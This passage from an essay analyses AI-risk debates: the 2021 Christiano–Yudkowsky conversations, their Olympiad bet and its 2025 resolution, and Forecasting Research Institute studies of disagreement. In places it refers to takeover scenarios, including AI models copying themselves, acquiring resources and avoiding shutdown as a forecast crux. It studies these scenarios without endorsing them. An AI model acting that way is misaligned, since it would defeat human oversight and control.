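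Predictions could also fail to test the disagreement. Christiano expected the chipmaker Nvidia to lose the high markup on its products. Nvidia's profits have since been enormous, so he seems to have misjudged the chip market, but this doesn't count in Yudkowsky's favor because Yudkowsky had no opinion on the question.

Bets would also have been hard to settle, because Yudkowsky's firmest predictions were about the period after AI crossed some threshold, when by his own account nobody would be alive to pay or collect. Christiano was willing to accept that their disagreement might have no early test, but he said that in that case Yudkowsky should stop claiming that past events had vindicated him. This seems fair, since a view that led to no distinctive predictions about GPT-3 or AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, can't gain support from them afterwards.

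Christiano said his "main update from this conversation" was that Yudkowsky did not expect a company to appear from nowhere with a hugely profitable model, even though he thought one might appear with a model that could end the world. This changed Christiano's picture of Yudkowsky's beliefs, but he still called the theories behind them "bonkers". On the four-level scale, the change counts as understanding. It was useful because it ruled out a whole class of bets that would not have tested their disagreement.

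Later in the autumn, Yudkowsky posted one piece of news that he considered slight evidence for Christiano. He also posted about EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play. He thought this result, if true, falsified Christiano's view of current AI, and they spent part of their last conversation on it. About three months after the first chat, they finally agreed on a bet about the International Mathematical Olympiad.

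### The "mainline" dispute

In the question session of March 2022, a commenter called Vaniver asked why Yudkowsky's statements seemed to come from one coherent picture of the future, while his opponents often said things that were merely "not absurd". Yudkowsky used "mainline" to mean the course of events he expected. Vaniver complained that Ngo had seemed to offer optimistic possibilities to counter Yudkowsky's pessimism, without saying what Ngo himself thought would happen.

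Christiano and Shah both rejected the ideal. Christiano said that he had a broad distribution over possible futures and answered questions with probabilities, whereas Yudkowsky would sometimes give up and say that the future is hard to predict. Shah thought that talking about a mainline meant keeping one hypothesis and dropping the others. Arithmetic supports his view. A story with five steps, each 80% likely given the ones before it, has only a 33% chance of coming true, even if its author finds it vivid and coherent.

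Soares pointed to a different mistake, which is that people often describe a hopeful future by listing good features and may not notice that the features can't occur together. He compared this to claiming to picture a number that is both odd and even, which can't be supported by showing that 7 is odd and 14 is even. Three features that each seem 50% likely would all occur one time in eight if they were independent, but never if they were incompatible. Soares suggested describing at least one hopeful world in full detail, and he asked Shah to do this for Yudkowsky the next time they talked.

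These two points are compatible because a concrete story can expose a contradiction even if the story is unlikely. Shah agreed that the technique was useful when another commenter explained it this way. The remaining disagreement was about bias. Vaniver argued that leaving details open allows people to believe in a 5% chance of doom when the real figure is 100%. Shah replied that open details only push an estimate in one direction if the person already leans that way. Yudkowsky suspected that nearly everyone leans towards optimism, but Shah did not accept that this was true of himself.

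This helps to explain the failed search for bets. Someone who thinks in a few detailed scenarios may have firm views about how they end but none about next year's revenue from Codex, while someone who thinks in probabilities has a number for both and takes the first person's silence for evasion. The difference also affects what counts as changing one's mind. Christiano can report moving from 33% to 40% on fast takeoff, but Yudkowsky would change his mind only if a new fact contradicted his scenario. The 2021 group discovered this problem only after the series was over. Debaters with such different habits would benefit from agreeing in advance on what counts as a concession.

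### What the participants wrote next

Most of what followed the conversations was more argument. In December 2021 Yudkowsky published a fictional dialogue attacking "biological anchors", Cotra's method of estimating when AGI will arrive by comparing AI with brains and evolution. Karnofsky replied later that month that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of Cotra's report. He wrote that it was meant to give a soft upper bound on the arrival date and did not assume that today's methods would lead to AGI. Cotra and Karnofsky both worked for the field's largest funder, so the debate could have changed its grants, but MIRI's index of the conversations describes the arguments in each one and mentions no grant or project that came out of them.

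In June 2022 Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. He had held much the same view before his first chat with Ngo. Christiano answered the same month with a list of agreements and disagreements. He shared the worry that AI could deliberately take control from humanity, but disputed that researchers can learn little from failures before the decisive one. He also expected AI to speed up alignment research before it became uncontrollable, much as Ngo had argued the previous September. In August, members of DeepMind's alignment team published how far they agreed with each of Yudkowsky's points, and several doubted that the world needed a pivotal act.

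These lists are easier to use than the transcripts. A reader can see within minutes which steps of the argument Christiano accepts, and the DeepMind researchers' answers show that colleagues on the same team disagree. But each list records views at a single date, and without ratings from before September 2021, readers can't tell whether the conversations changed those views.

Some participants did mention learning things. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work, thanked the first two debaters and said he had picked up a few new ideas, though that falls far short of a new estimate of the danger. One idea was that humans may think as they do partly because so little knowledge can pass through the genes.

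### Whether readers changed their minds

Rafael Harth surveyed other readers below the first transcript of Christiano and Yudkowsky. He asked them to place themselves on a scale from 1 (full agreement with Christiano) to 9 (full agreement with Yudkowsky), before and after reading. The median answer moved from 5 to 7, but only 35 people replied, and the mean moved less, from 5.2 to 6.06. With so few answers, a handful of people near the middle can shift the median by two points.

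Alexander found a second sign of movement on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public questions. The site's estimated probability that Christiano's four-year doubling would come first fell by about 4% after the debate, to 69%. Alexander concluded that Christiano had won in absolute terms but Yudkowsky had gained ground. An advantage of the forecast is that Metaculus users try to be accurate and did not have to say which debater they preferred. But the group of users changes over time, and they also read other news. It's hard to attribute such a small change to the debate without knowing how much the figure normally drifts over a few weeks.

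Harth's respondents had chosen to read a very long transcript, the third in a series, and then look through its comments. Many probably already found Yudkowsky worth reading. The survey was under the post, so most would have rated their earlier opinion from memory after reading. One respondent reported no change because the post was too confusing to follow.

Yudkowsky also argued much more than Christiano did. Readers first saw hours of commentary from Yudkowsky, which included only the passages of Christiano's essay that Yudkowsky had picked out to attack. When Christiano did speak, he was mainly trying to set up a bet. One reader said they had expected a slight move towards Christiano, if any. Another asked why, since Christiano had made almost no arguments and Yudkowsky had made many.

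Another commenter observed that people predictably move towards the thesis of whatever they have just read. Someone who starts at 50% and already knows that a one-sided text will leave her at 60% should either move to 60% before reading it or discount the text. One reader came close to discounting in this way. He said the new arguments would have nudged his own model towards Yudkowsky, but he had expected them to be stronger, and his overall opinion would have moved the other way.

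The survey therefore suggests only that some readers felt closer to Yudkowsky's views after reading a lot of his writing. We don't know whether they would have moved as far after an equally long reply from Christiano, and nobody seems to have tested whether the shift lasted.

### A moderated event in 2026

The Harvard event that Kestin and Soares studied in March 2026 was shorter and better measured. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned him for 35, and the audience had the last 13. Kestin had collected counterarguments beforehand from colleagues and from people in AI safety. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because learning from human writing may help them understand human goals better.

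Kestin was a facilitator, and nobody on stage was there to defend the opposite view. The event was therefore closer to Nemeth's devil's advocates than to the 2021 conversations, where Yudkowsky's opponents meant what they said. Soares, the speaker, also co-wrote the study. In both cases the audience moved towards the person from MIRI, who had done most of the arguing.

Unlike Harth's, this survey collected people's first answers before the talk, so the comparison did not depend on memory. The average estimate rose by 12 percentage points among people who had heard a little about the subject, by 10 among those with moderate knowledge and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. It fell by 4 among self-described experts. Estimates had not differed significantly with familiarity before the event, so the talk itself seems to have caused the differences.

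Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That may be true, but the fall comes from only two people. If two people change their answers for unrelated reasons, both answers will fall one time in four, which matches the study's p-value of 0.25. It is at least as likely that the experts had already heard the arguments.

The answer categories could also have hidden small changes. Respondents chose among seven ranges, one of which ran from 40% to 60%, so an expert who moved from 45% to 55% would appear not to have moved. This matters more for experts than for newcomers, because one good new argument should usually shift a well-informed person by only a few points. The survey also asked about familiarity only after the event, when an hour of discussion may have changed how much people thought they had known.

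Neither Harth's survey nor the Harvard study measured the debaters' views. A future organiser could easily do so by asking both speakers for exact probabilities on a few agreed questions before the debate and again six months later.

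## Bets between disagreeing researchers

Both sides can leave a debate believing they won, but a bet is harder to reinterpret because the bettors fix a question, a date and their probabilities before anyone knows the answer. If they also write down how each outcome would change their other beliefs, onlookers can later check whether they changed their minds as they said they would. The one bet to come out of the 2021 MIRI conversations had nearly all of these elements, at least on Christiano's side.

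### The terms of the Olympiad bet

In February 2022 Christiano wrote up the bet in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at one of the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. The Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students attempt six problems over two days, in sessions of four and a half hours. The AI had to exist before the contest it attempted and keep to roughly the same time limits as the students.

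Christiano had at first thought gold by 2025 was out of the question. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking at old problems and medal cutoffs. Students sometimes win gold by solving only four problems, and a computer can solve many geometry problems and inequalities without much insight. He later said that his first answer, and a wish to be consistent with it, had probably kept his final estimate too low.

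An AI might win gold in an easy year, so Christiano also made a separate, more confident claim. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at any of the four contests. He counted problem 6 as the hardest unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement). In those cases he counted problem 3 as the hardest.

One reader, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, thought the 8% and the 4% were too close together. He wrote that a specialised program might have scored 35 of the 42 points at the 2015 Olympiad without being close to solving problem 6.

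It's not obvious whose view was heterodox here. Another reader believed that most deep-learning researchers would give an estimate above 16%. Christiano guessed that most AI academics would agree with him, but he was uneasy about it and would have preferred Yudkowsky's position to be the more contrarian one.

### Scoring the bet in bits

The stake Christiano named was "epistemic credit", measured in bits. The winner's credit is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two men gave to whatever happened:

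- An AI wins gold: log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky.
- No AI wins gold: log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano.

An onlooker who had trusted the two equally would give Yudkowsky twice Christiano's weight after a gold, or 67% to 33%. Without a gold, the weights would be about 52% to 48% in Christiano's favour. Both men thought gold was unlikely, so its absence would have been only weak evidence of who was right. By his own probabilities, each expected to outscore the other by only 0.04 or 0.05 bits.

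This kind of scoring also gives people a reason to be precise. Yudkowsky had said "at least" 16%, and Christiano told him that if he wanted more credit for a gold, he should name a higher number in advance and risk more. At 32%, Yudkowsky would have gained 2 bits if there was a gold and lost 0.44 if there wasn't. He didn't name a higher number, so Christiano treated his forecast as 16%.

Doubling one's trust in somebody because of a single maths contest is a large change, and one reader proposed a factor of about 1.05 instead. Christiano mostly agreed and moved his remark about doubling to a footnote. Each bettor had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours, so the bet compared two quick guesses, while onlookers wanted to know whose picture of AI was right.

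### The updates Christiano announced

Christiano also said that a gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, where transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His probability of a hard takeoff would rise from 30% to 50%, because he would take a gold as evidence that progress depends more on engineering effort and social factors than on slow, smooth increases in model scale.

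Moving from 25% to 40% doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3, so Christiano was treating a gold as twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in a world where it doesn't. The same calculation for hard takeoff gives a ratio of about 2.3.

He gave no new figures for the case where no AI won gold, but they follow from his other numbers. A person's present estimate must equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome. So 0.25 = 0.08 × 0.40 + 0.92 × x, where x is his estimate for 2040 if no AI wins gold, and x is about 23.7%. His estimate would have fallen by little more than one percentage point, too little for anyone to notice.

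Two exceptions turned out to matter. Bronze or silver would not change his mind at all. If an AI won gold in some years without being able to solve the hardest problems, he would update in the same direction but "somewhat" less, an amount he never quantified.

### What happened in 2024 and 2025

Google DeepMind's specialised systems solved four of the six problems in 2024, enough for a silver medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*).

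One of the four was problem 6, but this doesn't refute Christiano's 4% claim. By his rule, problem 3 was the hardest that year because it was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra, and DeepMind's systems failed to solve problem 3. A trader commenting on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market about the bet, identified problem 6 as a functional equation, which is a type of algebra problem.

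Shortly before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted detailed rules on Manifold for deciding when he would concede. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but he would not give partial credit or let a company make a hundred full attempts and report the best one. In 2021, Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing "by end of 2025", which might cover an AI built after the contest. Christiano said he would have given that version a 10% chance, and regretted that Yudkowsky had never clarified it. At the time of Christiano's post, traders put the chance of a gold at 45%.

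OpenAI announced its result on 19 July and Google followed two days later. Willison notes that both scored 35 out of 42 by solving problems 1 to 5. That was just enough for gold. Both companies had also kept to the time limit, so the argument over "end of 2025" no longer mattered. A reader's comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* says the market resolved to yes "with Paul confirming", which meant Yudkowsky had won his one bit.

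No AI system solved Problem 6 in 2025, which counted as the hardest because it was combinatorics, so the event Christiano had given a 4% chance did not happen. He gets almost no credit for this because Yudkowsky never gave a competing probability. Even if Yudkowsky had said 8%, Christiano would have earned only 0.06 bits.

The contest juror's 2022 warning closely matched the result, including the 35 points and the unsolved combinatorics problem. But general-purpose language models won the medals, while he had imagined a purpose-built program and Christiano had mainly worried about traditional theorem provers.

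### Whether Christiano made the updates

Christiano conceded the bet, but he doesn't seem to have said publicly whether he changed his estimates for 2040 and for hard takeoff. In the comments on another Olympiad bet, *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, a reader asked whether the latest results had changed his mind, but got no answer.

There are signs that he had changed his mind earlier. A 2023 comment in that thread, apparently by Christiano, says that a gold that year would make him expect transformative AI "well before 2030". That would be a much bigger update than the one he announced in 2022, although a gold in 2023 would also have been stronger evidence than one in 2025. In his rules for the 2025 contest, he also wrote that four years of public progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected.

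A bettor should update as evidence comes in. On Christiano's 2022 figures, someone who gave gold a 45% chance just before the contest should already have been at about 31% for transformative AI by 2040, and should have moved only nine more points when the medals came. Anyone who looks for a change of mind only on the day a bet resolves will therefore miss much of it. Christiano's promise would have been easier to check if he had restated both estimates every year.

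His public statements have since become far more alarming than his earlier estimate of 40% by 2040. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he told a Toronto audience that November that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". In an interview published the same month (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down.

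Nothing ties this change to the bet. Field doesn't mention the Olympiad, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, presents the new predictions as a reaction to a report from METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do. AI also improved a great deal in the sixteen months after the medals, which would have changed most people's views even if they had never bet on anything.

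### How much the question could settle

Christiano had warned in 2022 that the bet wouldn't resolve most of his disagreement with Yudkowsky. He called it a "brute test" of an intuition about a field he had never worked in. Both men were hopeful about similar methods of proving theorems, so the result would provide little evidence about the nature of intelligence. It wouldn't test whether people should extrapolate trends, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate. It also wouldn't test his main argument for gradual takeoff, that progress is smooth where many companies compete, because few companies had invested in theorem proving.

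This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's promise to move 20 points towards a hard takeoff. A surprise in a neglected field might show that sudden effort can produce sudden progress, but progress could still be smooth in the crowded fields he cared about. Solving Olympiad problems also became less neglected during the bet. By 2025 OpenAI, Google and a smaller company, Harmonic, were all doing it, so it was no longer the neglected area he had in mind.

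Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little even about AI's mathematical ability. The US team's coach, Evan Chen, rates Olympiad problems on a scale where 5 is very easy and 50 is "brutal". He gave the five problems that the AIs solved ratings from 5 to 25, and the sixth a 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had so many problems at 25 or below. Google's systems had already solved a problem rated 40 at the 2024 Olympiad and one rated 30 from the 2025 US competition. So an AI with no new abilities could have solved those five problems, and even a much better one might have failed on the sixth.

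Epoch AI did see progress in reliability. Each company's model had one submission and produced five complete proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, which no program can check.

Epoch AI was asking how much the July 2025 medals added to what people knew in June. Christiano made his 8% forecast in 2022, when a machine that could write those five proofs would have surprised him. The medals can therefore count against his forecast even if they added little in 2025. But the easy set of problems does weaken them as evidence for Yudkowsky, since Christiano had said all along that a lucky year was the most likely way for him to lose.

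By then some spectators had forgotten what the bet was about. One commenter on the 2022 post had "lost track" of the models behind the disagreement, and recalled that people used to conflate Christiano's belief in slow timelines with his belief in smooth takeoff. An early gold medal is evidence against slow timelines, but it is much weaker evidence about whether AI will improve smoothly once it is powerful, which he and Yudkowsky had spent the autumn arguing about.

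### Other bets and open forecasts

In May 2023 a LessWrong user called azsantosk bet Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI, $500 that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2026. *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* gives the terms, which followed a Metaculus question but dropped its requirement that the AI be open-source. Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. azsantosk appears to have won the bet with the 2025 results. The two took opposite sides on an event that azsantosk saw as a sign of approaching superintelligence, but the terms did not cover how dangerous either thought AI was.

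Vassar asked by email how winning a bet like this could get people to update their views. Azsantosk replied that many people have no settled view, so they can accept any result without surprise. Getting them to commit to a prediction beforehand might make the surprise harder to avoid. He also said that if he lost, he would conclude that better search algorithms mattered more than bigger models.

A more recent disagreement would give more information. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They also disagree about how well such AIs would treat people. Patel mentions no stake, but Christiano's scoring works just as well on forecasts without one. If we take Kokotajlo's forecast as 50%, he would earn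 1.3 bits if the event happens. Erdil would earn 0.68 bits if it doesn't, which is about five times what Christiano could have won.

The answer might still not change what either man recommends. Patel reports that neither considers the gap between their probabilities huge, and that both think even the lower probability is high enough to require a serious plan.

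## Adversarial collaborations on AI risk

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent months looking for something to bet on, and the question they eventually found had little to do with their main disagreement. The main task in an adversarial collaboration is finding the right question. The opponents choose it together, often with a neutral moderator, and state in advance which results should change each opponent's view.

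### Kahneman's method and its record in other sciences

Scientists usually argue by criticizing one another's papers in print and replying to criticisms of their own. Each side defends data it collected alone, using methods it chose. Kahneman, a Nobel laureate, wanted opponents to design studies together. He worked this way on regret and on loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains), and in 2003 he argued that the method would make science more cumulative.

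It's less clear that adversarial collaboration changes minds. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) contacted 87 people from 18 projects for *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* and heard back from 29. When asked whether either side had changed its views, ten said yes, seven said no, and twelve said it was complicated. Some of the ten may have meant that only their opponents had changed their views. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not changed their views enough.

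Most of the 29 participants thought the joint work was better than their other research, and 27 were willing to do it again. But they had all finished or nearly finished a project, and people whose collaborations collapsed might be less enthusiastic. Tetlock and Clark also promote the method and have taken part in such projects.

One of those projects was a well-run test that produced no winner. Bowes (2025), *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity*, describes two studies with 6,181 Americans in total. Psychologists with rival theories tested who is slowest to revise beliefs in response to evidence: people on the political right, people at both extremes, or nobody in particular. The team preregistered its plans. The title of an earlier version of the paper, "The Answer Depends on the Question", summarized the result.

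Opponents can also agree on a test that matters little to any of them. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports one experiment from a collaboration between supporters of different theories of consciousness, describes how this happens. The collaborators want experiments for which every theory makes a prediction, but the theories try to explain different things. Some need extra assumptions to make a prediction about a given experiment, so their supporters have little confidence in it. The test may then address a peripheral point, and supporters whose prediction fails can have little reason to give up their theory.

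### A tournament that moved neither side

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that it recruited 89 experts on particular risks and 80 superforecasters, who are generalists selected for an accurate record on short-range questions. From June to October the participants worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives both to be accurate and to write arguments that made others more accurate.

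The AI experts and superforecasters in the tournament did not persuade each other much. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance that it would cause human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%. The experts were more worried about every extinction risk in the tournament, but the gap was widest for AI.

Readers offered several explanations for this. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments that AI could cause human extinction, and could not absorb them in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people might think recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to argue with them.

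The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) scores the tournament's forecasts on the short-range questions that had resolved, 38 of 172. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more.

| AI result | Probability from experts | Probability from superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
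| Score reached on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts beat the superforecasters by 1.9 bits on the Olympiad question and by about 6 bits on all four questions together, using the same scoring as for the bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky. If the questions were independent, someone who had trusted both groups equally should now favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the evidence is much weaker because the questions aren't independent: fast progress in language models drove all four results.

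The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and climate technology helps to explain why. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen. (The AI and climate experts were probably different people, so this may be a coincidence.) Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two crude rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue.

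The institute had hoped that short-range accuracy would show whose long-range risk forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how much risk they saw by 2100. Skeptics of AI risk therefore can't dismiss the worried participants as bad forecasters, but the AI results don't settle the argument about extinction in the worried participants' favor either.

### Eight weeks of looking for cruxes

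The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with fewer people and a single topic. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had all put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the team expected each of them to give more than 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended some of them.

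Both groups forecast the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an "existential catastrophe", defined as extinction or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Participants then argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a one-hour video call with someone from the other group, in which the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative.

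The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. The organisers gave the sceptics a series of essays by Karnofsky on why this century might be unusually important, and most of the sceptics attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Rosenberg and colleagues mention no comparable sceptical readings or sessions for the concerned group. If exposure to the other side's arguments were enough to change minds, the sceptics' views should have moved more than the concerned group's.

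The sceptics' median forecast hardly changed, going from 0.10% to 0.12%. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them, not counting a sixth rise that only corrected a typing error. The group's mean fell slightly, from 0.54% to 0.46%, so it's hard to say that the sceptics became more worried.

The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, with six people lowering their estimates and none raising them. Three of the six attributed the change to the public and political attention AI risk received after the release of GPT-4. One of them had gone from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown in AI development now seemed more likely. A fourth had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. A fifth had shifted some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover short of catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. So at most three of the 11 concerned participants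 became less worried for reasons that might have come from the discussions.

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. The first was that the two groups had not engaged with or understood each other's arguments. At the end, they asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side and compared the answers. Both groups said the sceptics thought that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. Both also said the concerned group pointed to rapid progress, unsolved technical problems and the commercial pressure on AI companies to be careless.

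This is good evidence of understanding, though it falls a little short of the standard for the second level of effect. The researchers judged whether the summaries matched, but they never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, and some volunteered that it hadn't. The match was also incomplete. Several sceptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI dangerous enough to cause extinction. A few concerned participants touched on this argument, but it isn't one of the four headings under which the researchers grouped the concerned side's account of scepticism. Timing later turned out to be one of the largest differences between the groups.

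### How to score a crux

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, they should be able to name events that would narrow their disagreement. Participants and staff suggested about 250 possible questions about such events. The team collected ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and hour-long forecasts on four more, some of which were more careful versions of the quick questions. It ranked the questions using two measures.

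Value of information is how much a person expects to change their forecast on a large question once a smaller question is answered. Let u be someone's current probability of catastrophe and c the probability that the answer to the smaller question is yes. Let u₁ be the person's forecast of catastrophe after a yes and u₀ the forecast after a no. As with Christiano's estimates for 2040, the present forecast has to equal the average of the possible later ones:

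u = c × u₁ + (1 − c) × u₀.

The value of information is then

VOI = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u),

where D(x, y) = x log(x/y) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − y)), with logarithms to base 10. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability forecasts are. It treats a move from 0.1% to 0.2% as more important than its size in percentage points suggests, which suits a study where half the participants began near zero.

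Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned person at 25% who finds a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would lower the forecast to 6.2% and a no would raise it to 29.7%. The numbers are consistent, because

25% = 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%.

D is 0.0536 for the large move and 0.0025 for the small one, so the value of information is 0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025, or about 0.0127. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.244 to this person, so the question is worth about 5% as much as the oracle. That percentage was typical for the best question each concerned participant found. For the sceptics, the typical figure was about 10%, but they had much less uncertainty to remove.

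A question can matter a great deal to two people without bringing them closer. The second measure, value of discrimination, is how much the answer is expected to narrow the gap between two people's forecasts. For forecasts a and b, take the gap to be G(a, b) = D(a, b) + D(b, a). Then

VOD = G(a, b) − [w × G(a₁, b₁) + (1 − w) × G(a₀, b₀)].

The subscripts again mark the forecasts after a yes and after a no, and w is the pair's combined probability of a yes. To find w, one converts each person's probability to odds, takes the geometric mean (the square root of their product), and converts the result back to a probability. A positive VOD means the pair's forecasts should end up closer together, and a negative VOD means they should end up further apart.

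The best crux for bringing sceptics and concerned participants together was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. It was the strongest crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs with one participant from each group. The report works through the pair in the middle of the ranking, whom it calls Blake and Yael.

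| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe by 2100, current forecast | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Forecast if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Forecast if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

The pair's combined probability of a yes is 22.17%. On the logarithmic scale, the gap between them is 0.493 now, and it would be 0.696 after a yes and 0.401 after a no. The weighted average of the last two is 0.466, a fall that Rosenberg and colleagues put at 5.35%. Taking 5.35% off the current gap of 22.7 percentage points gives their figure of 21.48, so the pair can expect to close the gap by a little over one point. Averaging the gaps in percentage points instead gives 21.7.

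How much the answer is expected to narrow the gap depends on whose probabilities one uses. On Yael's figures, the expected gap is still 22.7 points, because nobody can expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction on average. On Blake's figures it is 20.9, since he thinks METR will probably not find these abilities and Yael will become less worried. Most of the agreement this question can produce would come from concerned people becoming less worried after several uneventful years. The sceptics' median would rise tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%, if METR did find these abilities, but they gave that finding only a 1% chance.

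### Why the best questions did so little

The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that a weak result was likely from the start, because people who could find a question that settled most of their disagreement would already disagree less. The full report contains a counterexample in which Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both think extinction would be about 90% likely if explosive economic growth occurred by 2030 and less than 1% likely otherwise. They disagree only about whether that growth will occur, which Alice thinks is 1% likely and Bob thinks is 44% likely. Learning whether it does would remove over 99% of their disagreement. The 2023 search could in principle have found a crux like this, so its failure to do so is informative.

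Part of the difficulty is mathematical, because a sceptic who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% can't coherently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%. But the questions that affected one group's forecasts also tended to have little effect on the other's, as these median forecasts of catastrophe show.

| If this happens by 2030 | Sceptics: yes / no | Concerned: yes / no |
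|---|---|---|
| METR finds the dangerous abilities | 1% / 0.1% | 25% / 22.8% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 0.1% / 0.1% | 6% / 32.4% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction at least 5% | 1% / 0.02% | 28% / 16.7% |
| Experts accept a solution to alignment in principle | 0.1% / 0.1% | 2% / 23.8% |
| US growth averages 4% a year or more from 2023 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 25% / 25% |

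Each figure is a separate median and may come from a different person, so the columns don't average out exactly. Even so, the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in practice, while the concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research. The median member of each group found near-term economic growth uninformative, though people often treat it as a test of how powerful AI is becoming.

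Wording also spoiled some questions. Both groups thought it mattered whether AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. One question was whether researchers would publish four peer-reviewed examples of this by 2030, but it scored zero for the median person in both groups. One concerned participant said such examples were too easy to produce, and a sceptic expected more such papers whatever happened.

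For each group, the most informative question that would resolve by 2030 was whether its own peers would change their minds. The concerned group's version was about the researchers Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda, four of whom had taken part in the 2021 MIRI conversations. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered said their own views would not shift at all if these five changed their minds. But the concerned group would update a little if superforecasters became more worried.

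Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that participants simply meant to follow their friends. Someone who trusts Shah's reasoning may assume that if he halves his estimate, he has seen evidence that would also convince them. That inference is sensible, but it makes for a poor joint test. The question about the five researchers was expected to widen the gap between the middle pair from 30 points to about 33, more than any other question. Relying on others' judgment can also delay a response to evidence, because if everyone in a group waits for respected colleagues to react, nobody responds until someone judges the evidence directly.

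All these scores rest on people's guesses about how they would react, which show signs of being poor. The team asked twice about a scenario in which AI causes two deadly disasters, the second larger than the first. The median concerned participant said this would put the chance of existential catastrophe at 37% in ten-minute forecasts, but at 17% in the hour-long version, below the group's starting point. Concerned participants also expected new AI policies to make little difference to their forecasts, yet three of them lowered their forecasts that spring because of political attention to AI.

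### Disagreements that 2030 will not settle

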